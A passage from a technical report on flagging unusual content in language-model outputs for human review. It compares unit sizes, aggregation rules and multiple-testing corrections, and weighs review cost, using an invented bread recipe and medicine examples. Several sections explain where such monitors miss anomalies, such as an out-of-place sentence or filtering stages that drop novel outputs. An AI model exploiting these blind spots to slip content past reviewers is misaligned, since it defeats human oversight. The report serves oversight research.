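The question-based scores mostly reversed the ranking, with sentences ahead in seven of the ten combinations. Bouchard and colleagues explain this using the example claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". One possible question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model may therefore give a different correct answer each time, and the score will count this variation as a sign of error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids the problem but reveals the expected answer.

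The original sentence listed all five professions, so a question about what professions she held has one complete answer. Disagreement between answers is then better evidence of whether the model knows it. The larger unit supplies the context that makes the question precise. The test design may also have favored sentences, since each sentence received two questions and each claim only one.

This is one reason to choose the unit and the score together. NovAScore's question-answering test for novelty could have the same difficulty with small claims, because several stored facts may correctly answer a question about a single claim. The question-answering test did worse than entailment in Ai and colleagues' experiments, but they did not check whether larger units would have helped.

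The support score is easy to reuse for novelty, like the agreement score for code, because $1 - c(u)$ measures how novel a unit is relative to the model's other answers. Labels would also change with the unit when scoring novelty. The 0.08 advantage for claims does not carry over to novelty, because it comes from a test of whether unsupported units were false. Falsehood and novelty can differ, since a model can repeat a familiar falsehood in all eleven answers or state something new and correct in only one.

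A cutoff is also specific to the score and the data used to set it. When Bouchard and colleagues moved cutoffs between the two datasets for Llama 4's answers, the F-score fell by at most 0.03 for claims and 0.05 for sentences. Moving a cutoff from one sentence score to another was much worse, in one case lowering the F-score from 0.60 to 0.31. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) found larger errors when the data changed more. The study set cutoffs for 19 uncertainty scores to catch a chosen share of wrong answers to trivia questions. For most scores on Llama 3 8B, the share caught differed from the target by less than 0.05 on average when the cutoff came from other trivia questions, but by 0.07 to 0.30 when it came from mathematics problems. Neither study moved a cutoff between units of different sizes. Since size also changes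 the distribution of scores, a pipeline that switches from claims to sentences should set its cutoff again.

### When exact labels favour the larger unit

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids unreliable labels. Its benchmark, SALT, consists of tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, predicting the output of a program, or writing the complement of a DNA sequence. A program generates the tasks and their answers in advance. It then labels each unit of a model's output by comparing it with the unit at the same position in the correct answer, so no person or model has to judge the output.

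Amit and colleagues' main results cover six tasks, more than 50,000 units and over 50 models. The smallest units, called atoms, are single items such as one number in a matrix, and the larger units are lines, such as a row of the matrix. They scored both kinds of unit using the model's token probabilities and using the confidence models stated in words, and the probabilities worked better.

Confidence separated correct lines from incorrect ones clearly better than it separated correct atoms from incorrect ones (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹), whereas Bouchard and colleagues found an advantage for small units. The atom scores were particularly poor within a single answer, where the AUROC for many models lay between 0.45 and 0.7. The within-answer AUROC matters for reviewers because a score can do well when it ranks units from all outputs together, just by telling hard tasks from easy ones, and still be little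 help in finding the faulty part of one output.

The two studies differ in what their small units contain. A claim is a complete statement, which an entailment model can compare with ten other answers. An atom may be a number only one or two tokens long, so its score depends on far fewer probabilities than a line's score does.

They probably also differ in how errors are distributed. In SALT, mistakes lead to more mistakes. If 15% of the earlier atoms in an answer were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. Amit and colleagues confirmed the causal link for the DNA task by editing the earlier atoms and letting the model continue. Averaging strengthens the signal when many atoms in a line are wrong together, as it does for a slight shift that runs through a whole text, but weakens it when one claim in an otherwise sound sentence is false. Whether a larger unit helps therefore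 depends on how much of it is anomalous.

Exact labels still involve a choice about boundaries. SALT compares units by position, so if a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, SALT compares every later letter with the wrong one. Most of those letters count as errors even though the model followed the rule correctly and may well have been confident about them. This could make atom-level confidence look worse than it is. Amit and colleagues also tried a flexible alignment, which changed the results for some tasks, but they kept strict positions because they consider them more realistic.

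They also found that the best score for ranking units was the sum of the token log probabilities rather than an average. A sum makes longer units look less certain, which may help in arithmetic because longer numbers are harder to get right. But in a novelty queue, summed surprisal would put long sentences first whatever they contained.

SALT's approach could also supply exact labels for the test suggested earlier, in which a team plants new claims in routine outputs. If the outputs came from a template, the team would know which tokens, lines and paragraphs contained something new.

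### Four anomalies at four sizes

An invented example shows how the effects combine. A model has written a bread recipe with four paragraphs of four sentences each, and each sentence contains four claims or instructions, for a total of 64. The reference set consists of recipes, household guides and gardening guides. There are four versions of the recipe, each with one thing that is wrong or new.

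- *A strange number in a familiar sentence.* "Heat the oven to 230 degrees, put the loaf in, bake it for 350 minutes and cool it on a rack." Ordinary recipes say 35 minutes.
- *Familiar claims in the wrong place.* Between kneading and baking comes the sentence "Open the smoke alarm, take out the battery, wipe the contacts and close the cover." Household guides contain the same instructions.
- *Familiar claims joined into a new conclusion.* "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide and seedlings grow faster in it, so cover the dough and leave it in the greenhouse." The reference set contains all four parts, and even recommends a greenhouse as a warm place for dough, but never for the sake of the seedlings.
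- *A slight oddity throughout.* Every instruction is a little stiff, as in "Permit the dough to repose for one hour."

Suppose the scorer reads each unit without the text around it, and calibration gives ordinary units of every size an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer flags any unit that scores above 3. Each of the first three anomalies adds 8 to the total of the claim scores, but only in units large enough to contain everything that makes it odd. The fourth adds 0.5 to every claim score. If the noise is independent, each step up in size then halves the score of a local anomaly and doubles the score of the fourth.

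| Anomaly | Claim | Sentence | Paragraph | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange number | **8** | **4** | 2 | 1 |
| Familiar claims in the wrong place | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Familiar claims joined into a new conclusion | 0 | **4** | 2 | 1 |
| Slight oddity throughout | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | **4** |

*(Scores of the most affected unit, in standard deviations. Bold marks a flag.)*

Each unit size flags at most two of the four anomalies. Scoring by paragraph flags none, although each anomaly raises a paragraph's score by the same amount. Scoring both sentences and whole outputs flags three.

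The strange number scores high only if the scoring method is sensitive to numbers. Sentences about baking bread for 350 minutes and for 35 minutes may have very similar embeddings, so surprisal or an entailment test would be safer. The score for the joined claims depends on the decomposer. It is 0 if the list of claims omits the word "so", but it could be high if the decomposer outputs the conclusion as a separate claim, such as "Dough left in a greenhouse makes seedlings grow faster".

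The smoke alarm is the anomaly an expert would most want to see, but it is not flagged with any choice of unit. The sentence is ordinary by itself, and in a paragraph the surrounding routine text dilutes the signal. The solution is to keep the unit small but score it in context. Surprisal already does this if the scoring model conditions on the recipe up to that point, because "smoke alarm" is improbable after instructions about kneading. Most of the surprisal would fall on the first few words, since the rest of the sentence is predictable once the alarm has appeared. With embeddings, one could measure each sentence's distance from the rest of its output and compare that with the usual distance between a sentence and its recipe.

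Splitting an output into more units creates more chances for a false alarm. The cutoff would have to rise to about 4.1 for claims and 3.8 for sentences to give every unit size the same false-alarm rate per output. None of the flags in the table would change with these cutoffs.

Correlated noise weakens detection more. If the scores of each pair of claims in an output have a correlation of 0.2, the whole-output score for the slight oddity falls from 4 to about 1.1, and the oddity isn't flagged under any choice of unit. The sentence score for the joined claims falls from 4 to 3.2, which is above the original cutoff but below the raised one.

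## How do the scores of many units decide which outputs are reviewed?

A review queue usually lists whole outputs, so a pipeline that scores units needs an aggregation rule to turn each output's scores into one number. Two pipelines with identical unit scores can send different outputs to the reviewer if their rules differ.

### Five rules, five orders

Let an output have $n$ units with novelty scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and write $s_{(1)}$ for the highest score, $s_{(2)}$ for the next highest and so on. These are the common rules:

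| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$ |
| Maximum | $s_{(1)}$ |
| Mean of the top $k$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}$ |
| Share above a threshold $\tau$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i > \tau]$ |
| Mean weighted by importance | $\sum_{i} w_i s_i \,/\, \sum_{i} w_i$ |

*($\mathbf{1}[s_i > \tau]$ is 1 if the unit scores above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the importance of unit $i$.)*

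Suppose three answers about a medicine have five units each. Answer A gives one very strange dose and is otherwise routine. Answer B gives two ordinary doses and makes three odd remarks about the packaging. Answer C explains how the medicine works, in slightly unusual wording throughout. Each dose has an importance of 3, and every other unit has an importance of 1.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Order of review |
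|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit scores | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 5, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 | |
| Mean | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 | C, B, A |
| Maximum | 10 | 6 | 5 | A, B, C |
| Mean of the top 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 | B, A, C |
| Share above 4.5 | 20% | 60% | 40% | B, C, A |
| Weighted mean | 4.9 | 1.9 | 4.4 | A, C, B |

Every rule gives a different order, and each answer comes first under at least one of them.

The top-$k$ mean equals the maximum when $k = 1$ and the mean when $k = n$. It works best when $k$ is close to the number of odd units, which nobody knows in advance. The share of units above a threshold doesn't depend on how far above it they score, and it can be sensitive to the choice of threshold. Lowering the threshold from 4.5 to 3.5 raises C's share to 100% and moves C to the front.

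Weighting units by importance ranks the strange dose above the odd packaging, but it requires a way to set the weights. NovAScore bases its salience weights on whether a summary mentions the unit, and a summary is likely to omit an odd aside.

Counting the units above a threshold, instead of taking their share, favours long outputs. The same problem arises in detecting new behaviour from system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system. Some earlier detectors counted the events that a model failed to predict, and others used the share of such events. Others set a threshold on the probability of the whole sequence, which falls with every added event. In *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces*, Fournier, Aloise and Costa (2023) used perplexity, which averages over the sequence, and reached an AUROC above 0.95 on most of the new behaviours they tested.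 These included misconfigurations and delays, which probably affect many events at once and so suit an average.

### Why long outputs set off more false alarms

Suppose a threshold flags an ordinary unit with probability $p$, independently of the other units. All $n$ units of an ordinary output stay below it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

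If each unit independently has a probability $p = 0.01$ of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 22% for an output of 25 units and 87% for one of 200. Splitting the same text into more units also raises this chance. If the 25 units are sentences and a decomposer turns each into five claims, the output has 125 units and a 72% chance of a false alarm. Calibrating the unit scores doesn't solve this, because the example already assumes that every unit has the same 1% chance of a flag.

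Ranking outputs by their highest unit score also favors long outputs, even though it uses no threshold. At a very high cutoff, the probability of a false alarm is close to $np$, where $n$ is the number of units and $p$ is the probability that a single ordinary unit exceeds the cutoff. An output of 200 units is therefore about eight times as likely to exceed it as one of 25. If a batch contains 5,000 ordinary outputs of each length, about 44 of the top 50 will be long ones.

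Correlation between units makes this problem less severe. It concentrates the false flags in fewer outputs, although the expected number per output is still $np$. If all the units of an output were always flagged together, the false-alarm probability would be 1% at any length. Real outputs lie somewhere between this case and independence.

The mean tends to have the opposite bias, because the average of a few scores varies more than the average of many. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) analyses this for detectors of machine-written text that average a statistic over tokens. If the cutoff is $\tau$, the share of human texts of length $n$ that such a detector wrongly flags is

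$$\alpha(\tau, n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\tau - \mu_0(n))\sqrt{\rho n}}{\sigma_0}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu_0(n)$ is the average human score at that length, $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation per token, and $\rho n$ acts as the effective number of independent tokens. If the human average is the same at every length, a cutoff that flags 1% of 400-token texts will flag 12% of 100-token texts.

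However, the average score of human-written text can also change with length. For the score that *How Short Is Too Short?* examines, a cutoff set on long texts flagged too few short ones, so the detector missed machine-written text rather than wrongly flagging human-written text. A team therefore has to measure whether its own score flags too many short texts or too few.

### Keeping false alarms level across lengths

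Recent work on text, mostly on watermarking and detecting machine-written text, offers several remedies. None of this work scores the novelty of units in model outputs, but its statistical methods would still apply if their assumptions hold.

One remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of units grows. Each unit gets a *p-value*, the probability that an ordinary unit would score at least as high. In an output with $n$ units, the Bonferroni correction flags a unit only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/n$, which keeps the false-alarm probability for the whole output at or below $\alpha$. For a limit of 5% per output, the limit per unit is 0.2% with 25 units and 0.025% with 200. If the scores follow a normal curve, these limits correspond to cutoffs of 2.9 and 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

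*ByteMark* (2026), which searches for a watermark by trying several possible tokenizers on a text, points out that this guarantee requires neither independence nor identical score distributions. The guarantee does require valid p-values, which are hard to obtain for extreme scores. Showing that a unit is in the top 0.025% takes about 4,000 ordinary units for comparison, or an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

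The correction also makes real anomalies harder to find in long outputs. A unit whose score is shifted by 3 standard deviations would pass the cutoff 55% of the time in a 25-unit output and 32% of the time in a 200-unit output.

*TextSeal* (2026) searches long documents for watermarked passages. It applies the Bonferroni correction to windows of text, which limits the probability of falsely accusing a human writer whatever the document's length. Searching for several passages at once requires a stricter correction, because 100 windows form 4,950 pairs. A novelty pipeline also needs a stricter correction if it scores every run of neighbouring sentences to avoid arbitrary boundaries. An output of 25 sentences contains 325 such runs, so the cutoff rises from 2.9 to 3.6.

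Bonferroni can be stricter than necessary when the scores are strongly correlated, as they are for overlapping runs. An alternative is to calibrate the maximum itself:

1. Collect routine outputs that the reviewer would not need to see.
2. Score all their units and record the highest score in each output.
3. Use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the cutoff for new outputs.

*ByteMark* describes this method for its tokenizers. The reference maxima already reflect any correlation between units, so nobody has to estimate it. But the method assumes that new routine outputs resemble the reference outputs in length, subject and layout. *ByteMark* runs every text through the same set of tokenizers, but outputs differ in their number of units, so a novelty pipeline needs a separate cutoff for each range of lengths.

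Setting one cutoff on outputs of all lengths would hide how much more often it flags long outputs. Suppose nine in ten reference outputs have 25 units, the rest have 200, and the cutoff flags exactly 1% of all reference outputs. If the units are independent, it would flag about 0.6% of the short outputs and 4.7% of the long ones. *NormDetect* (2026) similarly warns that on websites, a threshold that meets its target on pooled human documents can flag far more human text in one section, such as reviews or recipes.

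*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) also calibrates on whole reference documents, so it doesn't have to assume that tokens are independent. Its guarantee covers the decision about a single document, so someone who screens 10,000 ordinary documents at a false-alarm rate of 5% should still expect up to 500 false alarms. The guarantee also doesn't show that the score can detect anything, since a useless score can have a valid false-alarm rate.

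To limit false alarms over a whole batch, one can control the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all $m$ units in the batch, finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,q}{m},$$

and flags the $i$ units with the smallest p-values. The false discovery rate then stays at or below $q$. Suppose a batch has 1,000 units, $q$ is 0.1, and the five smallest p-values are 0.00004, 0.00009, 0.00012, 0.00035 and 0.002. The procedure flags four units, provided that all later p-values are also too large. Bonferroni, with a limit of 0.0001, flags two.

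*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the procedure to test many edits to prompts, because 60 tests at the 5% level would produce about three false findings by chance. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) applies multiple testing to detecting false statements. The standard procedure assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a particular way. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli published a stricter version that allows any dependence.

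A low false discovery rate for units doesn't guarantee a low one for outputs. Suppose the procedure flags 100 units, of which 10 are false alarms. If the 90 real anomalies come from nine very unusual outputs and the false alarms come from ten ordinary ones, more than half of the 19 outputs in the queue are there by mistake. Applying the procedure to one p-value per output, computed from the output's maximum unit score, avoids this.

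A fixed review budget needs no cutoff, but the ranking still has to treat short and long outputs fairly. The p-value of the maximum can serve here too. If $N$ reference outputs have a similar length and $r$ of them have a maximum at least as high as the new output's, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + r}{N + 1},$$

and the reviewer starts with the lowest values. With 999 reference outputs, the lowest possible value is 0.001, and about ten of every 10,000 ordinary outputs would reach it by chance. The top of the queue would therefore contain ties, which the pipeline could break by how far each maximum exceeds the highest reference maximum.

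### Why averaging won in a test of factuality

The most direct comparison of aggregation rules concerns errors. Bouchard and colleagues tested how well an answer's aggregated score tracked its overall factuality. Averaging did best overall. A geometric mean and an average weighted by rank each beat it in about a fifth of the combinations of model and score. Using the lowest score in each answer reduced the correlation with factuality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, a large loss when the best correlations for each model were between 0.60 and 0.74 on biographies and between 0.37 and 0.62 on science and geography. (Low scores are the suspicious ones here, so the minimum corresponds to the maximum of a novelty score.)

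They defined overall factuality as the share of an answer's units that were correct, which is itself an average. If $c_i$ is the probability that unit $i$ is correct, the expected share of correct units is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

whether or not the errors are correlated. The mean of well-calibrated unit scores is therefore the natural estimate of this target. The probability that the answer contains any error is a different quantity. If the errors are independent, it equals

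$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

and one low value can dominate it.

For example, suppose one answer has 24 claims that are each 99% likely to be correct and one that is 20% likely, while a second answer has 25 claims that are each 95% likely. The mean probability is 95.8% for the first answer and 95.0% for the second, so a reviewer who ranks answers by the mean would check the second one first. But the first answer has an 84% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 72% for the second. A reviewer who has to catch every error should start with the first answer's doubtful claim.

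The minimum is also more sensitive to noise than the average. The best claim scores had an AUROC of only 0.80, so the lowest score in an answer may well belong to a correct claim.

Bouchard and colleagues still allow the minimum for high-risk uses, where flagging any possibly unsupported claim matters more than estimating average factuality, but they did not measure how well it flags such claims. A reviewer looking for one unfamiliar claim has a similar aim. The drop of 0.10 to 0.17 shows that the maximum is a poor summary of a whole output, but given that aim, it is not a reason to avoid the maximum in novelty scoring.

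### What finer units cost

Calculating surprisal takes one run of the model, whichever units are used. For scores that compare units with other text, the number of comparisons grows with the number of units, and sometimes with the square of that number. Bouchard and colleagues compared each answer with ten others to the same prompt. The answers were short, around 80 to 160 words, and each had about 5 sentences and 25 claims.

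| What the score compares | Comparisons per answer | Computing time per model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence with ten whole answers | 50 | 0.5 hours |
| Each claim with ten whole answers | 250 | 2.5 hours |
| Each sentence with every sentence of ten answers | 250 | 2.5 hours |
| Each distinct claim from all the answers with ten whole answers | 750 | 7.5 hours |
| Each claim with every claim of ten answers | 6,250 | Not run |

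*(Approximate figures. The times are for one modest graphics processor and exclude the time to generate text.)*

For a longer output with 25 sentences and 125 claims, comparing every claim with every claim in ten similar outputs would take about 156,000 comparisons, while comparing each claim with the ten whole outputs would take 1,250. Using fewer answers for comparison also saves work. Increasing the number of answers from one to three raised the AUROC for claims by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

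Scoring an output by asking questions about each claim also requires many new answers from a language model. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) split 485 answers from GPT-4o into 9,035 claims, generated 20,387 questions about them and collected 61,161 short replies, or about 126 per original answer.

Scoring novelty by searching an index of reference claims avoids most pairwise comparisons, but each unit still needs an embedding and a search. For 10,000 outputs of 25 claims each, that means 250,000 embeddings and searches, plus a call to the decomposer for every output.

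### Splitting only some sentences

One way to reduce the cost is to split a sentence into claims only where this seems likely to help. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, developed such a method for estimating uncertainty. A model answers the same prompt five times, and an entailment model compares each sentence of one answer with the other four. It gives the probability that the other answer supports the sentence, contradicts it, or does neither, which counts as "neutral". The method averages these probabilities over the four answers and then follows one of three rules:

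- *Keep.* If "neutral" is not the most likely label, score the sentence whole.
- *Split.* If "neutral" is the most likely label but the probabilities of support and contradiction differ by more than 0.1, divide the sentence into claims and score those.
- *Skip.* If "neutral" is the most likely label and the two probabilities are within 0.1 of each other, leave the sentence out.

In one example, a sentence states that Darren Aronofsky directed the film *Black Swan* and wrote it with Mark Heyman. Another answer supports most of this but doesn't list Aronofsky among the writers. Splitting the sentence isolates the doubtful claim that Aronofsky co-wrote the film.

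Luo and colleagues' method splits only about a quarter of sentences, and they report that this takes about 60% less total inference time than splitting every sentence. The method also tracked factuality better in most of their tests. On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, the strength of its correlation with factuality was 0.71, compared with 0.57 when every sentence was split and 0.55 when none was.

They attribute part of the gain to grouping units by topic before averaging. As printed, however, the formulas for this step cancel out. Unit $h$ has uncertainty $U(h)$ and belongs to topic $k$ with weight $\gamma_{h,k}$, and each unit's weights sum to 1. The size of a topic, $M_k$, is the sum of its weights. Averaging within topics and then weighting each topic by its size gives

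$$\sum_k \frac{M_k}{\sum_j M_j} \cdot \frac{1}{M_k} \sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\, U(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_h U(h),$$

where $N$ is the number of units. This is the plain mean. Yet removing the topics weakened the correlation from 0.37 to 0.20 on a second dataset, so the program that produced these results must differ from the formulas, or the comparison changed something else as well.

The rule for skipping sentences is a bigger problem for novelty scoring. A neutral sentence, which the other answers neither support nor contradict, may be irrelevant, or it may contain something none of them mentions. The smoke-alarm sentence in the bread recipe would probably be neutral to every other recipe, and the method could discard it before scoring. Luo and colleagues found that 40 to 70% of sentences were neutral and that roughly 30 to 50% of those qualified for splitting, which implies that the method skips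 between a fifth and a half of all sentences. The researchers acknowledge that it can skip false content when the entailment model misjudges a sentence, especially in medical or legal text.

For scoring novelty, it would be better to reverse the rule so that the pipeline skips sentences that other outputs clearly support and splits the neutral ones. The amount of work saved would depend on how repetitive the outputs are.

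### Coarse scores first, fine scores second

The pipeline can also reduce computation across outputs by scoring every output roughly, then applying a score that takes more computation only to the highest-ranked tenth. With the figures for short answers above, scoring sentences in every answer and claims in one answer out of ten takes an average of 75 comparisons per answer, compared with 250 for scoring claims in every answer.

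The fine score can't recover outputs that the coarse score has removed. To reach the top tenth, an output's mean score has to be about 1.3 standard deviations above average. If the noise is independent, the earlier 25-sentence summary with one odd sentence would be expected to score 2 standard deviations above average and would get through about three times in four. With correlated noise, it would be expected to score only 0.8 above and would get through about one time in three.

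Taking the mean causes most of this loss. The coarse stage has already scored the sentences, so it can rank outputs by their highest sentence score without further comparisons. The odd summary would then almost always pass this stage. The coarse stage could still miss a fainter anomaly confined to one claim in a long sentence.

Some novelty appears only in the output as a whole, such as a slight oddity throughout the text or an unfamiliar combination of familiar claims. If the unit-level stage drops every output that has no unusual unit, it will discard outputs with this kind of novelty. An output that scores very high as a whole should therefore stay in the queue even when no single claim explains the score.

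A team can estimate what the coarse stage misses by running the fine stage on a random sample of the outputs it rejected. If a sample of 300 contains nothing worth flagging, the share of rejected outputs that should have been flagged is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). Among 9,000 rejected outputs, up to 90 could still have been missed.

### What to show with a flagged unit

A reviewer who reads 50 outputs of 25 sentences each reads 1,250 sentences. In the same time, the reviewer could read 250 flagged sentences, each with the two sentences before it and the two after it. But if the passage is too short, the reviewer may be unable to judge the flagged unit.

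There is little evidence on how much context reviewers need. Two members of Bouchard and colleagues' team checked 410 extracted claims and found 13 (3%) that a reader couldn't understand without the surrounding text. But understanding a claim, such as the smoke-alarm instruction, takes less context than deciding whether it belongs where it is.

As with reasoning traces, the earlier text can show where a problem began. Fan and colleagues describe a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a biography to match. They tried raising each claim's uncertainty when the claims before it seemed unreliable. On biographies, this increased the automatic score's average AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.856. But a reviewer who sees only a late claim from such a biography could correct a detail and miss the earlier mistake that produced it.

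Software released by Bouchard and colleagues can rewrite an answer using only the claims with high confidence scores. Because the rewritten answer may look more reliable than it is, the software also returns the original answer, a score for every claim and a list of the claims it removed. In novelty review, highlighting each claim's source sentence in the original answer would also let the reviewer check whether the decomposer changed the claim.

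The reviewer also needs the user's prompt, since an instruction that looks odd may be what the user asked for. The nearest reference text helps too, because the reviewer can dismiss a flag in seconds if the output only rewords that text. If the two differ by one number, such as 35 minutes in the reference and 350 in the output, the reviewer can immediately see what is new.
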